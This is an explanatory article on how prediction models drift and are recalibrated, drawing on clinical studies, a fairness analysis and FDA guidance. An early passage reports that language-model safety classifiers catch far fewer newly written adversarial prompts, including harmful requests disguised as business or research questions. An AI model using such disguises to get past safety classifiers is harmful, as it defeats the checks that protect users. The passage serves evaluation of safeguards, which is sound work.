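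Testing a detector on archived events can give a false warning when the inputs have drifted, because old recordings don't pass through today's sensors. Suppose all live scores rise by 1.5 because the sensors now read high. Archived events keep their old scores, so only 20% of them pass the refitted threshold, although the detector still catches 75% of real events. Planting fresh test events at the sensors avoids the false warning. Stored prompts also avoid it when only the language model has changed, because the input text is the same as before.

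The more dangerous error occurs when real events change. If their scores fall by 1.5 while the scores of archived events stay the same, the test still reports 75% detection when the true rate is 20%. Planting more events of the old kind would not correct this error.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) shows how this develops in malware detection. Researchers trained a detector on three months of files and tested it on later months. Malware families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware. The detector caught 97% to 99% of the known families but 70% to 96% of the new ones. Testing on an archive of known families would not have revealed the difference, and neither did the AUC, which never fell below 0.998.

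The gap can be much wider for language models. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten safety classifiers on public test prompts and on 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate classifier overall, was right on 91.0% of the public prompts and 33.8% of the new ones. Young suspects that some public prompts were in the training data. But many of the new prompts disguised harmful requests as business or research questions, so they may also have been harder. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) likewise warns that public collections often repeat old attack templates that many classifiers already recognise.

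Operators can add recent events to the archive, but most of the events they confirm will be ones that the detector flagged, so the kinds it misses are the least likely to be added. To find those, staff have to check some cases that set off no alarm. If one case in 1,000 is a true event, they would have to check more than 1,000 such cases on average to find one missed event.

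## What repeated recalibration has shown in clinical prediction

Researchers have followed some clinical prediction models for a decade or more. In most of these studies, the predicted probabilities became inaccurate, but the ranking of patients stayed about as accurate as before. A calibration layer can correct this kind of drift.

### Kidney injury and heart surgery

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, describe two long-term studies of prediction models. In one, researchers built models to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, using 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals, and tested them on admissions up to 2012. The AUC stayed at roughly 0.75, but the share of patients with the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and the models increasingly overestimated the risk.

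The other record concerns EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. It covers 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland.

| | Start of the period (2001) | End of the period (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Observed mortality | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Average predicted mortality | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Observed divided by predicted | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Approximate correction needed, in log-odds | −0.33 | −1.05 |

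The mortality predicted by EuroSCORE rose because patients were older and more of them had recently had a heart attack. Surgeons may also have accepted riskier patients because anaesthesia and aftercare had improved. Operations were nevertheless getting safer. The AUC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 and showed no systematic decline.

This is the strongest case for recalibration. A layer refitted every year would have kept the average prediction close to the observed mortality, and a quiet calibration chart would mostly have been accurate. The layer's intercept would also have recorded the drift, since the necessary correction roughly tripled. (The last row of the table is a rough estimate from the averages.)

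But a single constant would not have corrected every error. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013) found in *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery* that the effects of some risk factors, such as the urgency of the operation, stayed fairly stable, while others, including surgery on the thoracic aorta, came to carry less risk than the original model assumed. After a constant shift, the model would still overestimate risk for those patients relative to the rest. A steady AUC does not rule out such errors, because a changed effect in a small group hardly alters the overall ranking.

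*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) compared seven kinds of kidney model on veterans' admissions. All of them kept their discrimination but lost calibration, though random forests and neural networks drifted less than regressions. The models overestimated risk more as event rates declined. Their calibration also diverged when the relation between the predictors and the outcome changed, so the right correction depended on the model.

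*Validation is not enough*, a 2026 study of deployed clinical AI systems, similarly reports that calibration consistently deteriorated before discrimination did, and by more. The deterioration was more closely associated with missing inputs and data delays than with changes in the patient population. Staff can often repair a missing data feed, but a refit might compensate for it before anyone investigates.

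Ranking holds up less well when a model moves to a different population. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 cardiovascular disease models in which the median AUC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in new data. About a third of the fall occurred because the new patients were more similar to one another, and recalibration could not have recovered the rest.

### Recalibrating or retraining a transplant model

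Instead of refitting a calibration layer, developers can retrain the model by estimating all its coefficients again. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel, 2021) compared the two approaches on a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. American transplant authorities use such predictions to help decide who receives donor lungs. They introduced their scoring system in 2005 and updated it only in 2010 and 2015.

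The researchers built their model on 2,853 transplants from 2007 to 2009, when one-year mortality was 17.8%. They then tracked its performance over 10,948 transplants from 2010 to 2015, when one-year mortality was 13.2%. In the main comparison, they updated the model on each quarter's patients and tested it on the next quarter's. They also tried updating it every two years on two years of data. One updating strategy, closed testing, uses statistical tests to choose between no update, recalibration and retraining.

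| Strategy | Brier score, quarterly | AUC, quarterly | Slope, quarterly | Brier score, two-yearly | AUC, two-yearly | Slope, two-yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| Recalibrate intercept | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 | 0.114 | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| Recalibrate intercept and slope | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 | 0.114 | 0.605 | 0.80 |
| Closed testing | 0.116 | 0.575 | 0.12 | 0.114 | 0.602 | 0.58 |
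| Retrain | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 | 0.114 | 0.601 | 0.57 |

Simple recalibration clearly outperformed retraining when updates were quarterly. Retraining on a single quarter of data gave a calibration slope of 0.02, which means the differences between predicted risks were almost entirely noise. Retraining on two years of data did nearly as well as recalibration. It did best when repeated every quarter on the latest two years of patients, with a Brier score of 0.113, the same as for recalibration.

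The AUC differs slightly between never updating and recalibrating because the researchers pooled all the quarters. Recalibration keeps patients in order within a quarter, but patients from different quarters passed through different layers, so their order relative to each other could change.

The model still predicted poorly after recalibration. Giving every patient the period's average risk of 13.2% would have scored 0.115. The model without updates scored worse than this baseline, and the best recalibrated version improved on it by less than 2%. The model's AUC was about 0.60, meaning it separated higher-risk from lower-risk patients only weakly, which limits how much a calibration layer can improve its predictions.

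The quarterly results also depend on outcomes being available sooner than they would be in practice. A transplant patient's outcome takes a year to observe, but the researchers used each quarter's outcomes to correct predictions for the next quarter. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (Levy, Coppa and colleagues, 2022) criticises this design and reports that, in its own data, ignoring the delay made updating look better than it was.

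### Why small samples favour recalibration

An average quarter had 456 transplants and 60 deaths. Adjusting the intercept means estimating one number from those deaths, while retraining means estimating 15, with only four deaths for each.

A standard approximation shows what this costs. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what actually happened. If someone fits p parameters to n patients by maximum likelihood, random error in the estimates raises the average log loss on new patients by about

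p/(2n).

With one quarter of transplants, estimation noise adds 15/912, or 0.016, to the log loss when retraining and 2/912, or 0.002, when recalibrating the intercept and slope. The Brier scores imply that the recalibrated model improves on a constant prediction by only about 0.01 in log loss, so the noise from retraining was larger than that improvement. With two years of data, retraining adds only about 0.002.

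Retraining is worthwhile when the old coefficients have become so wrong that they harm predictions more than this noise would. Recalibration starts from the old coefficients, which came from a larger sample, and changes only their common scale and the average risk. This is a considerable advantage if the coefficients' relative sizes are still roughly right.

Recalibrating a model can worsen its calibration when nothing has changed. In simulations with a constant event rate, reported in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, every updating method moved the calibration intercept and slope further from their ideal values than leaving the model alone did. When the event rate drifted, updating mainly improved the intercept, while the AUC equivalent and the slope were similar with and without updating.

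### A COVID-19 model that updated itself

Levy and colleagues tested automatic updating during much faster drift, using the records of 34,912 patients admitted with COVID-19 to a New York hospital system between March 2020 and April 2022. The share of patients who survived for 28 days rose from 77% in the early data used to build and first test the models to 89% among the 25,677 later patients.

Their program rechecked calibration on the latest 2,000 patients after every 500 new ones. It used the integrated calibration index (ICI), the average gap between the predicted probabilities and a smooth curve of the observed frequencies. If the ICI exceeded 0.03, the program updated the model. It waited 28 days for outcomes before using them.

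The table gives results on the later patients for two of the three models, NOCOS (a small regression) and XGBoost (which combines many decision trees).

| Update | NOCOS: AUC | NOCOS: ICI | XGBoost: AUC | XGBoost: ICI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.758 | 0.119 | 0.762 | 0.109 |
| Recalibrate intercept | 0.753 | 0.021 | 0.759 | 0.015 |
| Recalibrate intercept and slope | 0.755 | 0.016 | 0.759 | 0.016 |
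| Retrain with the same predictors | 0.749 | 0.014 | 0.749 | 0.015 |
| Retrain with newly chosen predictors | 0.758 | 0.019 | 0.736 | 0.017 |

Adjusting one number removed more than 80% of the calibration error in both models. Retraining brought no clear gain and lowered the AUC of XGBoost, even though it had far more data than in the transplant study, with over 200 deaths in a typical window and only a few predictors. Replacing a drifted model with a retrained one therefore does not always improve predictions.

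Levy and colleagues also calculated net benefit, which measures whether using a model leads to better decisions. For a treatment threshold t,

net benefit = (true positives)/n − (false positives)/n × t/(1 − t).

A doctor who treats patients once their risk reaches 20% accepts four unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so net benefit at that threshold counts a false positive a quarter as much as a true positive. Without updates, the COVID-19 models had a negative net benefit over a wide range of thresholds, meaning doctors would have done better to treat nobody than to follow the models. The updated models generally had a positive net benefit.

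### Models that stayed weak

Recalibration can stop a model from doing harm without making it useful. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients with a 50% alert threshold, the drift lowers the model's net benefit from 0.04 to −0.08. Refitting the layer removes all the alerts, which brings the net benefit to zero.

The Kenyan study of child mortality came close to this outcome. Ogero and colleagues recalibrated the pneumonia model from Malawi described earlier and three models from Uganda that predict death from infectious disease. Before recalibration, the pneumonia model badly underestimated risk (intercept 0.81). All four models improved, but none was perfectly calibrated on later patients.

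Ogero and colleagues stress that recalibration does not change how the children are ranked. They compared the net benefit of the four models on 1,120 children who met the criteria for all four. At thresholds between 20% and 40%, the pneumonia model had a slightly higher net benefit than the other models and than treating all or none of the children, but no model had a substantial net benefit.

The remaining miscalibration may explain part of this result, and 1,120 children are too few to measure small differences well. The patients had also changed. In the pneumonia study, the share of children with severely low blood oxygen rose from 13.4% in the recalibration data to 24.0% in the later data. Ogero and colleagues expect the gains from repeated recalibration to level off and suggest combining several models instead.

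### A program that chooses the smallest sufficient update

Retraining can add noise and recalibration can leave a weak model in place, so a hospital needs a way to choose between them. Davis developed three tools that together detect drift and select an update (*Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments*).

The first tool is a dynamic calibration curve, which estimates how predicted risks currently correspond to observed ones. In a simple version, let z_t be the log-odds of the prediction given to patient t, and y_t the outcome. The curve's own estimate of the risk is

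c_t = σ(α_t + β_t·z_t).

After each outcome, the program adjusts the curve slightly in the direction that would have reduced its error:

α_(t+1) = α_t + η(y_t − c_t)

β_(t+1) = β_t + η(y_t − c_t)z_t.

The program adjusts the step size η automatically. If the predictions are well calibrated, α stays near 0 and β near 1. This is the same kind of update as in the self-adjusting layers described earlier, but the curve is used only to measure calibration, and patients never receive its output. The distance between c_t and the prediction is a current estimate of the calibration error.

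The second tool, a drift detector called Adwin (adaptive windowing), keeps a window of these errors from recent patients. It divides the window at many possible points and compares the average error in the older and newer parts. When the newer errors are larger by more than chance would explain, it raises an alarm and discards the older part. The hospital uses the patients in the remaining window for the update. Davis's version does not respond to improvements in calibration.

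The third tool, introduced in *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2019), selects the update. It is designed to limit overfitting and account for limited data. It evaluates each candidate update on many random resamples of the patients and recommends a simple one if a more complex one would not perform better. It works with any kind of model, including random forests.

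The closed testing procedure from the transplant study is an older solution for regression models. Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, compare a retrained model with progressively less simple alternatives, using the same new data:

1. Test the retrained model against the original. If it does not fit significantly better, keep the original.
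2. Otherwise, test it against the original with a new intercept. If it does not fit significantly better, change only the intercept.
3. Otherwise, test it against the original with a new intercept and slope. If it does not fit significantly better, recalibrate both. If it does, use the retrained model.

One model for predicting whether a prostate cancer is harmless was developed on patients of whom 20% had a harmless cancer. Among 278 men from a screening programme, the share was 49%. The model's calibration slope in these men was almost perfect at 1.01, but its intercept was 2.58, and the updating procedure changed only the intercept. Retraining the model would have given a slope of 0.86 in new patients, or 0.76 if it had used only the first 100 men.

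In another example, with 822 brain-injury patients, the procedure selected retraining because the effects of individual predictors had changed. The AUC rose only from 0.84 to 0.85. In smaller samples of the same patients, the procedure usually kept the original model or recalibrated it. When the procedure selects recalibration, therefore, the coefficients may still be sound, or there may be too few patients to show that they aren't.

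Vergouwe and colleagues also simulated patients for whom the original model was still correct. With five events per coefficient, the procedure wrongly selected an update in 7% to 8% of samples, slightly above the intended 5%. This helps explain its poor quarterly results in the transplant study. At that rate, it would make nearly two unnecessary updates over 24 quarters even if nothing changed. In the transplant study, it selected retraining five times, and each later update started from the previous version of the model, including any noise in it.

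The last test can also be used to monitor for masking. If the retrained model fits significantly better than the recalibrated one, the calibration layer is hiding a fault that it cannot repair. *Learning from drops*, a 2026 review of blood tests for cancer, similarly advises that recalibration may be enough when discrimination is preserved, but that the model may need revising if the relations between predictors and outcome have changed.

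### Surgical predictions by race and sex

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, ran this kind of maintenance program on 1,739,666 surgical cases from US veterans' hospitals between 2013 and 2023. They trained random forests on the 2013 cases to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. The models did not use race or ethnicity as inputs. From 2014, they compared the original models with updated versions every quarter.

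The program monitored calibration in the whole population. When it raised an alarm, it could keep the current model, correct the intercept, correct the intercept and slope, or fit a more flexible calibration curve, but it could not retrain the model.

| | Death | Readmission | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC in 2013 | 0.877 | 0.760 | 0.851 |
| Number of recalibrations | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Years of recalibration | 2014, 2018 | 2014 (twice), 2017, 2018, 2020 (twice) | 2014, 2016, 2020 (twice) |
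| Overall calibration with updates | Stable | Restored | Stable |
| Overall accuracy with updates | Not restored | Restored | Not restored |
| Accuracy gap between women and men, original model | Widened | Widened | Widened |
| Effect of updates on that gap | Widened less | Returned to near its initial size | No effect |

The initial AUCs showed no clear difference by race or sex, although the estimates for women were imprecise. Later recalibration could do little to change the overall AUC or any AUC gap between groups, because everyone's predictions passed through the same layer.

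Recalibration can change a model's accuracy because accuracy depends on a threshold. The readmission model classified patients as high-risk if their predicted risk was above 8.8%. As the readmission rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3%, lower predictions moved some patients below that threshold, which would produce fewer false alarms but more missed readmissions. The updates restored the model's accuracy but reduced its sensitivity, the share of readmissions it caught, to below the initial level. Without updates, sensitivity had risen.

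For death and pneumonia, calibration stayed stable while accuracy remained below its initial level. This could be a sign of masking, but accuracy can also fall because more patients really are at high risk. A well-calibrated model then classifies more patients as high-risk, and most of them will not have the event. In 2013, only 3.7% of the patients whom the mortality model classified as high-risk died.

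The results by race also differed between models. The original pneumonia model became less accurate for both Black and White patients, but more so for Black patients. Updates improved accuracy in both groups but did not close the gap that had opened. For readmission, the gaps in accuracy and calibration between the two groups stayed stable with and without updates. Calibration gaps by race were generally stable in all three models, though they grew in 2023 for pneumonia and readmission.

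The results by sex show why the calibration gap between groups is a poor measure to monitor by itself. In the original pneumonia model, calibration got worse for men and stayed stable for women, so the gap narrowed. The updates improved calibration more for men, so the gap in later years was larger than it would have been without them. Monitoring only the gap would have made the original model look better, even though its calibration was no better for either sex.

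The accuracy gap is also hard to interpret. The models were more accurate for women than for men from the start, by 9 to 13 percentage points, largely because complications were rarer among women and the models raised fewer false alarms for them. But the models caught a smaller share of readmissions and pneumonias in women than in men, by 14 and 18 points respectively. Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory. They tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, and had too few patients to include other racial groups.

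### How an overall correction can harm a subgroup

About nine in ten of the surgical patients were men, so an update for the whole population mostly reflected the men's outcomes. Suppose a hospital system treats 9,000 men and 1,000 women each quarter, and a model gives each patient a 10% risk, which is accurate for both groups at first. Then treatment improves for a condition that affects only men, and their event rate falls to 8%.

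| After the change | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed events | 720 | 100 | 820 |
| Predicted events, original layer | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Observed divided by predicted, original layer | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Predicted events, refitted layer | 738 | 82 | 820 |
| Observed divided by predicted, refitted layer | 0.98 | 1.22 | 1.00 |

The overall calibration chart triggers an alarm, and the hospital refits the layer, which lowers everyone's predicted risk to 8.2%. The chart then shows perfect calibration. But the drift affected only men. The women's predictions were right before the refit and are now too low.

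A separate calibration chart for women would show the ratio of 1.22. However, with 82 events expected in a quarter, the count has a standard deviation of about 9 from chance alone, so an excess of 18 is only about two standard deviations. Reaching an alarm limit of three standard deviations would typically take two or three quarters of data.

Errors in a model's predictions take longer to detect when the outcome is rarer. The veterans' hospitals performed about 3,700 operations on women per quarter in the years after 2013. Around 1% of all surgical patients died, and the rate was lower for women, so probably fewer than 37 women died in a typical quarter. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths would then have a standard error of at least 16%, so even a national hospital system could easily miss an error of 22% in a single quarter.

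An overall update does not always lead to subgroup errors. Levy and colleagues checked their recalibrated COVID-19 models by sex, race, ethnicity and virus variant, and found only small differences in performance.

If a hospital finds an error, it can fit a separate layer for each group. In the example, a layer for women would restore their predicted risk to 10%. This can also improve the overall AUC, because women would then correctly rank above men. The order within each group would stay the same.

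Group-wise calibration can still miss two kinds of error. The first is a loss of discrimination. Suppose half of the 1,000 women have a true risk of 5% and the other half 15%, and the model used to tell them apart but now gives all of them 10%. The women's calibration chart is perfect, but their AUC has fallen to 0.5. The second is miscalibration within subgroups. If the two halves were younger and older women, the chart would look the same, because the overestimates in one half would cancel the underestimates in the other. Checking calibration by age as well would reveal this, but each additional division leaves fewer events in every group.

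## The dispute over recalibrating before the cause is known

In the example of the 9,000 men and 1,000 women, the hospital refitted its layer before it knew that only the men's risk had changed, which made the women's predictions wrong. Swaminathan and colleagues see a general danger in what they call reflexive recalibration, which is adjusting a miscalibrated model mathematically without considering what caused the miscalibration. They argue that this "solves a problem of scientific publishing", because it makes a bad-looking model look good, but that it can obscure problems that matter when doctors use the model.

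### The argument for finding the cause

Several of Swaminathan and colleagues' examples concern the Framingham model of heart disease risk, which researchers developed on a mostly white population. It later overestimated risk for Japanese American men and underestimated it for Indigenous Australians. In both cases, researchers replaced the model's average risk factors and disease rate with those of the new group, without discussing why the model had been wrong. Swaminathan and colleagues point out that changing the intercept for one ethnic group is equivalent to adding a coefficient for race, which usually requires a strong causal justification.

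Knowing the cause can also show that a constant shift is the wrong repair. One prostate cancer model came from a screening trial that recorded every participant's family history. Clinics may record it only when a relative's cancer was aggressive, so the same entry would indicate a higher risk in a clinic than in the trial. Adding a constant to everyone's log-odds would leave the predicted risk for men with a recorded family history too low relative to that for other men. Two dementia models remained miscalibrated after researchers refitted the intercept. They attributed this to the models having been developed on younger people, in whom weight and cholesterol have a different relation to dementia.

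An explanation like this lets any clinic with similar records expect the family-history problem without collecting outcomes first, whereas a refitted intercept helps only the hospital that fitted it. Many hospitals also have too few patients to refit the intercept. About 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, often with fewer than five beds.

### Two hospitals and one cancer model

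Swaminathan and colleagues imagine a model, developed at Hospital A, that predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. Hospital B finds it miscalibrated and recalibrates it. The cause is that the two hospitals' pathologists evaluate tissue differently, which leaves five possibilities:

| Pathology at the two hospitals | Better version of the model | Result of recalibrating without asking why |
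|---|---|---|
| A is typical and B is an outlier | Original, for most hospitals | Harm |
| B is typical and A is an outlier | Recalibrated, for most hospitals | Benefit |
| Both approaches are common | Whichever matches the hospital's pathology | Less than ideal |
| Three different approaches are common | Whichever matches, including a third version | Less than ideal |
| A is typical and B is about to copy it | Original, even at B | Harm |

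If Hospital B is an outlier, the recalibrated model still suits B's own patients, but it causes harm when other hospitals adopt it. If B is about to change how its pathologists grade tumours, its own patients are at risk. Suppose B's pathologists grade tumours more severely than A's, so the model gives 30% to a typical patient whose true risk is 20%. Recalibration corrects this by subtracting 0.54 from the log-odds. If B then adopts A's grading, the raw score for such a patient falls to the correct 20%, but the calibration layer lowers it to about 13%. B might not see the error in its outcomes for years, because cancer can take that long to return.

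The example is therefore mainly a warning against exporting a recalibrated model. A hospital that recalibrates only for its own use is worse off in just one of the five cases, if the refit corrects the effect of its pathology.

### The case for correcting first

Van Calster and colleagues emphasise the harm that wrong probabilities do while a hospital investigates the cause. Their 2019 article on calibration gives the example of a model that predicts whether fertility treatment will lead to a birth. Overestimating that chance gives couples false hope, and underestimating the chance of conceiving without treatment may lead a woman to undergo treatment she does not need and risk its side effects.

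The investigation may also fail to find the cause. The same article describes a model for predicting obstructed coronary arteries. In the patients used to develop it, 31% had the disease, compared with 44% of 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. A higher disease rate would normally make a model underestimate risk, but this one overestimated it, with a calibration intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63. Re-estimating the coefficients improved calibration, although the article does not explain the overestimation. Waiting for an explanation would have meant either using inaccurate risk estimates or doing without the model. Lenders can face the same difficulty, since Shoeibi and colleagues could not establish why default rates had risen in the LendingClub data.

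The wider literature on updating models mostly supports early correction. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a systematic review, advises that when a model ranks new patients well but gives them the wrong probabilities, simple recalibration often improves calibration about as much as a more complex revision. *Performance, Recalibration, and Implementation of In-Hospital Mortality Prediction Models for Myocardial Infarction* calls recalibration crucial because patients differ between regions and treatments improve. EuroSCORE, for example, has increasingly overestimated deaths.

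Researchers can also correct a model and look for the cause at the same time. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts enlarged coronary arteries in children with Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels. The researchers attributed its miscalibration to a difference in incidence, 2.4% in one city and 9.7% in another, and changed only the intercept.

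Swaminathan and colleagues would probably not accept this as a full explanation, because a fourfold difference in incidence itself has to have a cause. The children in one city might have been sicker, or the hospitals might have measured arteries differently. But it is hard to say how much explanation is enough. Swaminathan and colleagues criticise one study of heart and metabolic disease for naming a lower disease rate as the cause and then adjusting the intercept. Yet they also list it as an example of investigating causes, because it considered wider use of statins and a different definition of disease.

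The two sides have much in common. Andrew Vickers co-wrote the paper against reflexive recalibration and belongs to the research group behind the 2019 article. Swaminathan and colleagues accept that recalibration is often the right repair, and that finding a cause takes expertise and data that may not be available. They say that even a partial explanation can help. Van Calster and colleagues discuss many of the same causes, including referral patterns, changes in treatment and measurement error, and they recommend only that people consider updating a poorly calibrated model. In practice, the two sides disagree about what to do while the cause is still unknown.

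### A benchmark for Japanese intensive care

A doctor who uses a risk model to advise a patient wants the predicted risk to match the observed risk, but a health service may use the same model to judge hospitals by measuring the difference between the two.

Endo, Uchino and colleagues (2021), in *Development and validation of the predictive risk of death model*, studied this second use with 33,557 patients admitted to 44 Japanese intensive care units in one year. An existing model, APACHE III-j, gave them an average risk of death of 17.0%, but only 8.1% died in hospital. The researchers corrected the model in three ways:

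| | Original | New intercept | New intercept and slope | Flexible curve and an intercept for each unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed deaths divided by expected | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Calibration intercept | −1.32 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| AUC | 0.915 | 0.915 | 0.915 | 0.917 |
| Brier score | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| National EWMA chart of mortality | Outside limits | Within limits | Within limits | Within limits |

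The original chart was outside its limits for the whole year, which falsely suggested unusual performance. The result reflected differences between the Japanese patients and the earlier population used to develop the model. Nearly 60% of the Japanese admissions were for planned surgery, compared with a third in the original APACHE III study, and Endo and colleagues think this may have contributed.

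The miscalibration could also hide poor care. A unit with 50% more deaths than the Japanese average for similar patients would have had a ratio of about 0.72, which looks good. Recalibrating the intercept corrected this, which made the benchmark more useful.

However, the researchers fitted the corrections to the same patients they charted, so the national ratio had to be almost exactly 1. The quiet chart suggests that mortality was fairly stable during the year, but it does not show that care was good, because the researchers used that year's deaths to set the expected number.

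For this reason, refitting the intercept in a later year could remove a true signal. Suppose care gets worse nationwide and 20% more patients die, although they are no sicker on arrival. With the earlier year's correction, the ratio would be 1.20, and about 550 extra deaths would put the total more than ten standard deviations above the expected number. If the registry refitted the intercept on the new patients, the extra deaths would count as expected and the ratio would return to 1.00. The refitted model would give patients accurate risks, but the benchmark would no longer show that care had deteriorated.

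Endo and colleagues recommend regular checks, for example with each annual report, and updates when necessary. They also suggest adding the year of recalibration to the model's name. Readers would then at least know which year's deaths set the standard.

### Whether each unit became its own standard

A separate intercept for each unit could hide poor care even in the year of the fit. The average unit had about 760 patients and 62 deaths. If one such unit had 93 deaths, it would be about five standard deviations above average. But if the model used that unit's own intercept to calculate its expected deaths, the expected number would rise towards 93 and the ratio of observed to expected deaths would fall towards 1.

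It is unclear from the article's main text whether the charts included these intercepts. The AUC rose slightly, from 0.915 to 0.917, which suggests that the intercepts entered at least some of the predictions, because applying the same always-rising curve to every prediction cannot change the AUC. But eight of the 44 units still fell outside limits of three standard deviations on a plot of their ratios, and few would have done so if the expected deaths had included most of each unit's excess.

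The reported results are also difficult to reconcile. Endo and colleagues measure the variation between units by the average squared residual, and treat a value above 1 as more variation than chance would produce. They report no excess variation for this version of the model. But if the plot's limits used the same standard deviations, eight units at three standard deviations or more would alone give a value of at least 8 × 9/44, or about 1.6.

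Two units also crossed the upper limit on their individual EWMA charts. These charts started from each unit's own average mortality, so they are better at detecting a change within a unit than at identifying a unit that performed poorly all year. Endo and colleagues had not yet investigated the outlying units when they published. They note that differences between patients or errors in the data could also explain the results.

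### When a new score changes who gets treated

Recalibration can change treatment decisions even when the ranking of patients stays the same. *Multidimensional neuropsychological heterogeneity in obstructive sleep apnea* tested a model of depressive symptoms on 135 patients with sleep apnoea. The researchers had built the model on UK Biobank, a large British health database, and its probabilities were far too low for these patients. A new intercept cut the Brier score from 0.356 to 0.173 and left the AUC at 0.809. But at the old cut-off of 11.7%, the corrected model flagged every patient, while the original had flagged half of those without symptoms.

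Whether this is a mistake depends on where the cut-off came from. If doctors want to examine anyone with a risk above 11.7%, flagging everyone may be right, since 66% of these patients had symptoms. If someone chose the cut-off because it separated the uncorrected scores well, it should have changed when the scores were corrected.

A harder problem arises when treatment prevents the event that the model predicts. Suppose 1,000 patients a year have a 40% risk without treatment, and treatment halves that risk. Doctors treat anyone whose score is at least 30%, and each year the hospital refits the calibration layer to the latest outcomes.

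| Year | Score | Treated? | Events | Score after the refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 200 | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | No | 400 | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 200 | 20% |

The original score correctly estimated the risk without treatment. The refit replaces it with the risk after treatment, which is below the threshold, so the next patients go untreated and twice as many have the event. The cycle then repeats, averaging 300 events a year instead of 200. In practice, doctors do not follow a threshold so strictly, so the swings would be smaller.

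A calibration check on the refitting data would miss this, and the AUC would be misleading. If the hospital also had 1,000 patients with a 15% risk who never received treatment, the AUC would fall from 0.66 with nobody treated to 0.54 with the high-risk patients treated. A monitor would report that the model had become worse, even though its warnings were preventing events.

This is the clearest case for looking for the cause before recalibrating, and the cause may be easy to find in the treatment records. If a trial has shown that the treatment halves the risk, patients correctly scored at 40% should have an event rate of 20% when treated. Without such a trial, the hospital would need outcomes from comparable untreated patients, and it may have none.

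### Corrections that outlive the fault

Correcting first also makes later repairs harder. Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google warned of this in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). They described correction cascades, in which each model learns a small correction to the output of the one before. Each correction depends on the models before it, so improving one component can make the whole system worse.

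A single calibration layer can have this effect. In the ADNEX example, a layer that adds 0.81 to the log-odds raises a score of 6% to about 12.5%. Suppose the developers later find out why the raw scores were too low and repair the model, so that it returns 12.5% without the layer. If nobody removes the layer, the woman's corrected score rises to about 24%. A hospital that corrects first therefore has to record the correction, so that whoever repairs the cause knows to refit or remove the layer.

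### What American regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new application when a manufacturer makes a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Manufacturers can avoid repeated applications by getting planned changes approved in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that they describe the changes, how they will develop and test them, and what effects they expect.

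The December 2024 version of this guidance goes into detail. FDA wrote it for changes to AI devices in general, but one of its examples is a change to "only a certain set of coefficients", which could describe refitting an intercept and slope. Its recommendations are not binding. Among other things, it asks manufacturers to:

- state what will trigger retraining, such as observed drift;
- compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version;
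- record any change that fails its tests for reasons they cannot resolve, and not introduce it;
- explain which local conditions justify a change at one hospital but not at others;
- describe how they will monitor performance after an update, including in groups of patients, and whether they can return to an earlier version.

FDA suggests limiting how far automatic updates can go. It also recommends telling users what changed, which data the manufacturer used and how the device now performs. According to RAPS (2024), a professional society for regulatory specialists, the December 2024 version added a section on version control.

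Comparing each updated device with the original guards against a series of updates that each make it slightly worse. But this comparison might not reveal masking, because logistic recalibration leaves both versions with the same AUC on new patients. The manufacturer would also need a minimum acceptable AUC, which it could include among the test criteria that FDA asks it to set in advance.

One of FDA's examples addresses the problem of refitted alarm thresholds. A manufacturer wants to retrain a patient monitor to raise fewer false alarms. Its plan requires the new version's sensitivity to stay within a set margin of the original's, so a lower false-alarm rate alone would not be enough.

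The guidance comes closest to Swaminathan and colleagues' position where it asks for the reasons behind local changes. But a manufacturer writing a plan cannot know the cause of drift that has not happened yet. The plan can let observed drift trigger an update, so a manufacturer could follow it and still recalibrate without finding the cause, as long as the new version passed its tests.

These rules are still developing. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for such plans. In January 2025, FDA issued separate draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising this guidance is one of the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

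## Monitors that keep working behind an adapting layer

If planned updates refit a calibration layer, at least one monitor should track something the refit does not reset, such as a frozen copy of the original model or the total correction since launch. Some newer systems define in advance which shifts are harmless, so that the adapting part absorbs those and the alarm responds to the rest.

### A frozen copy of the launch version

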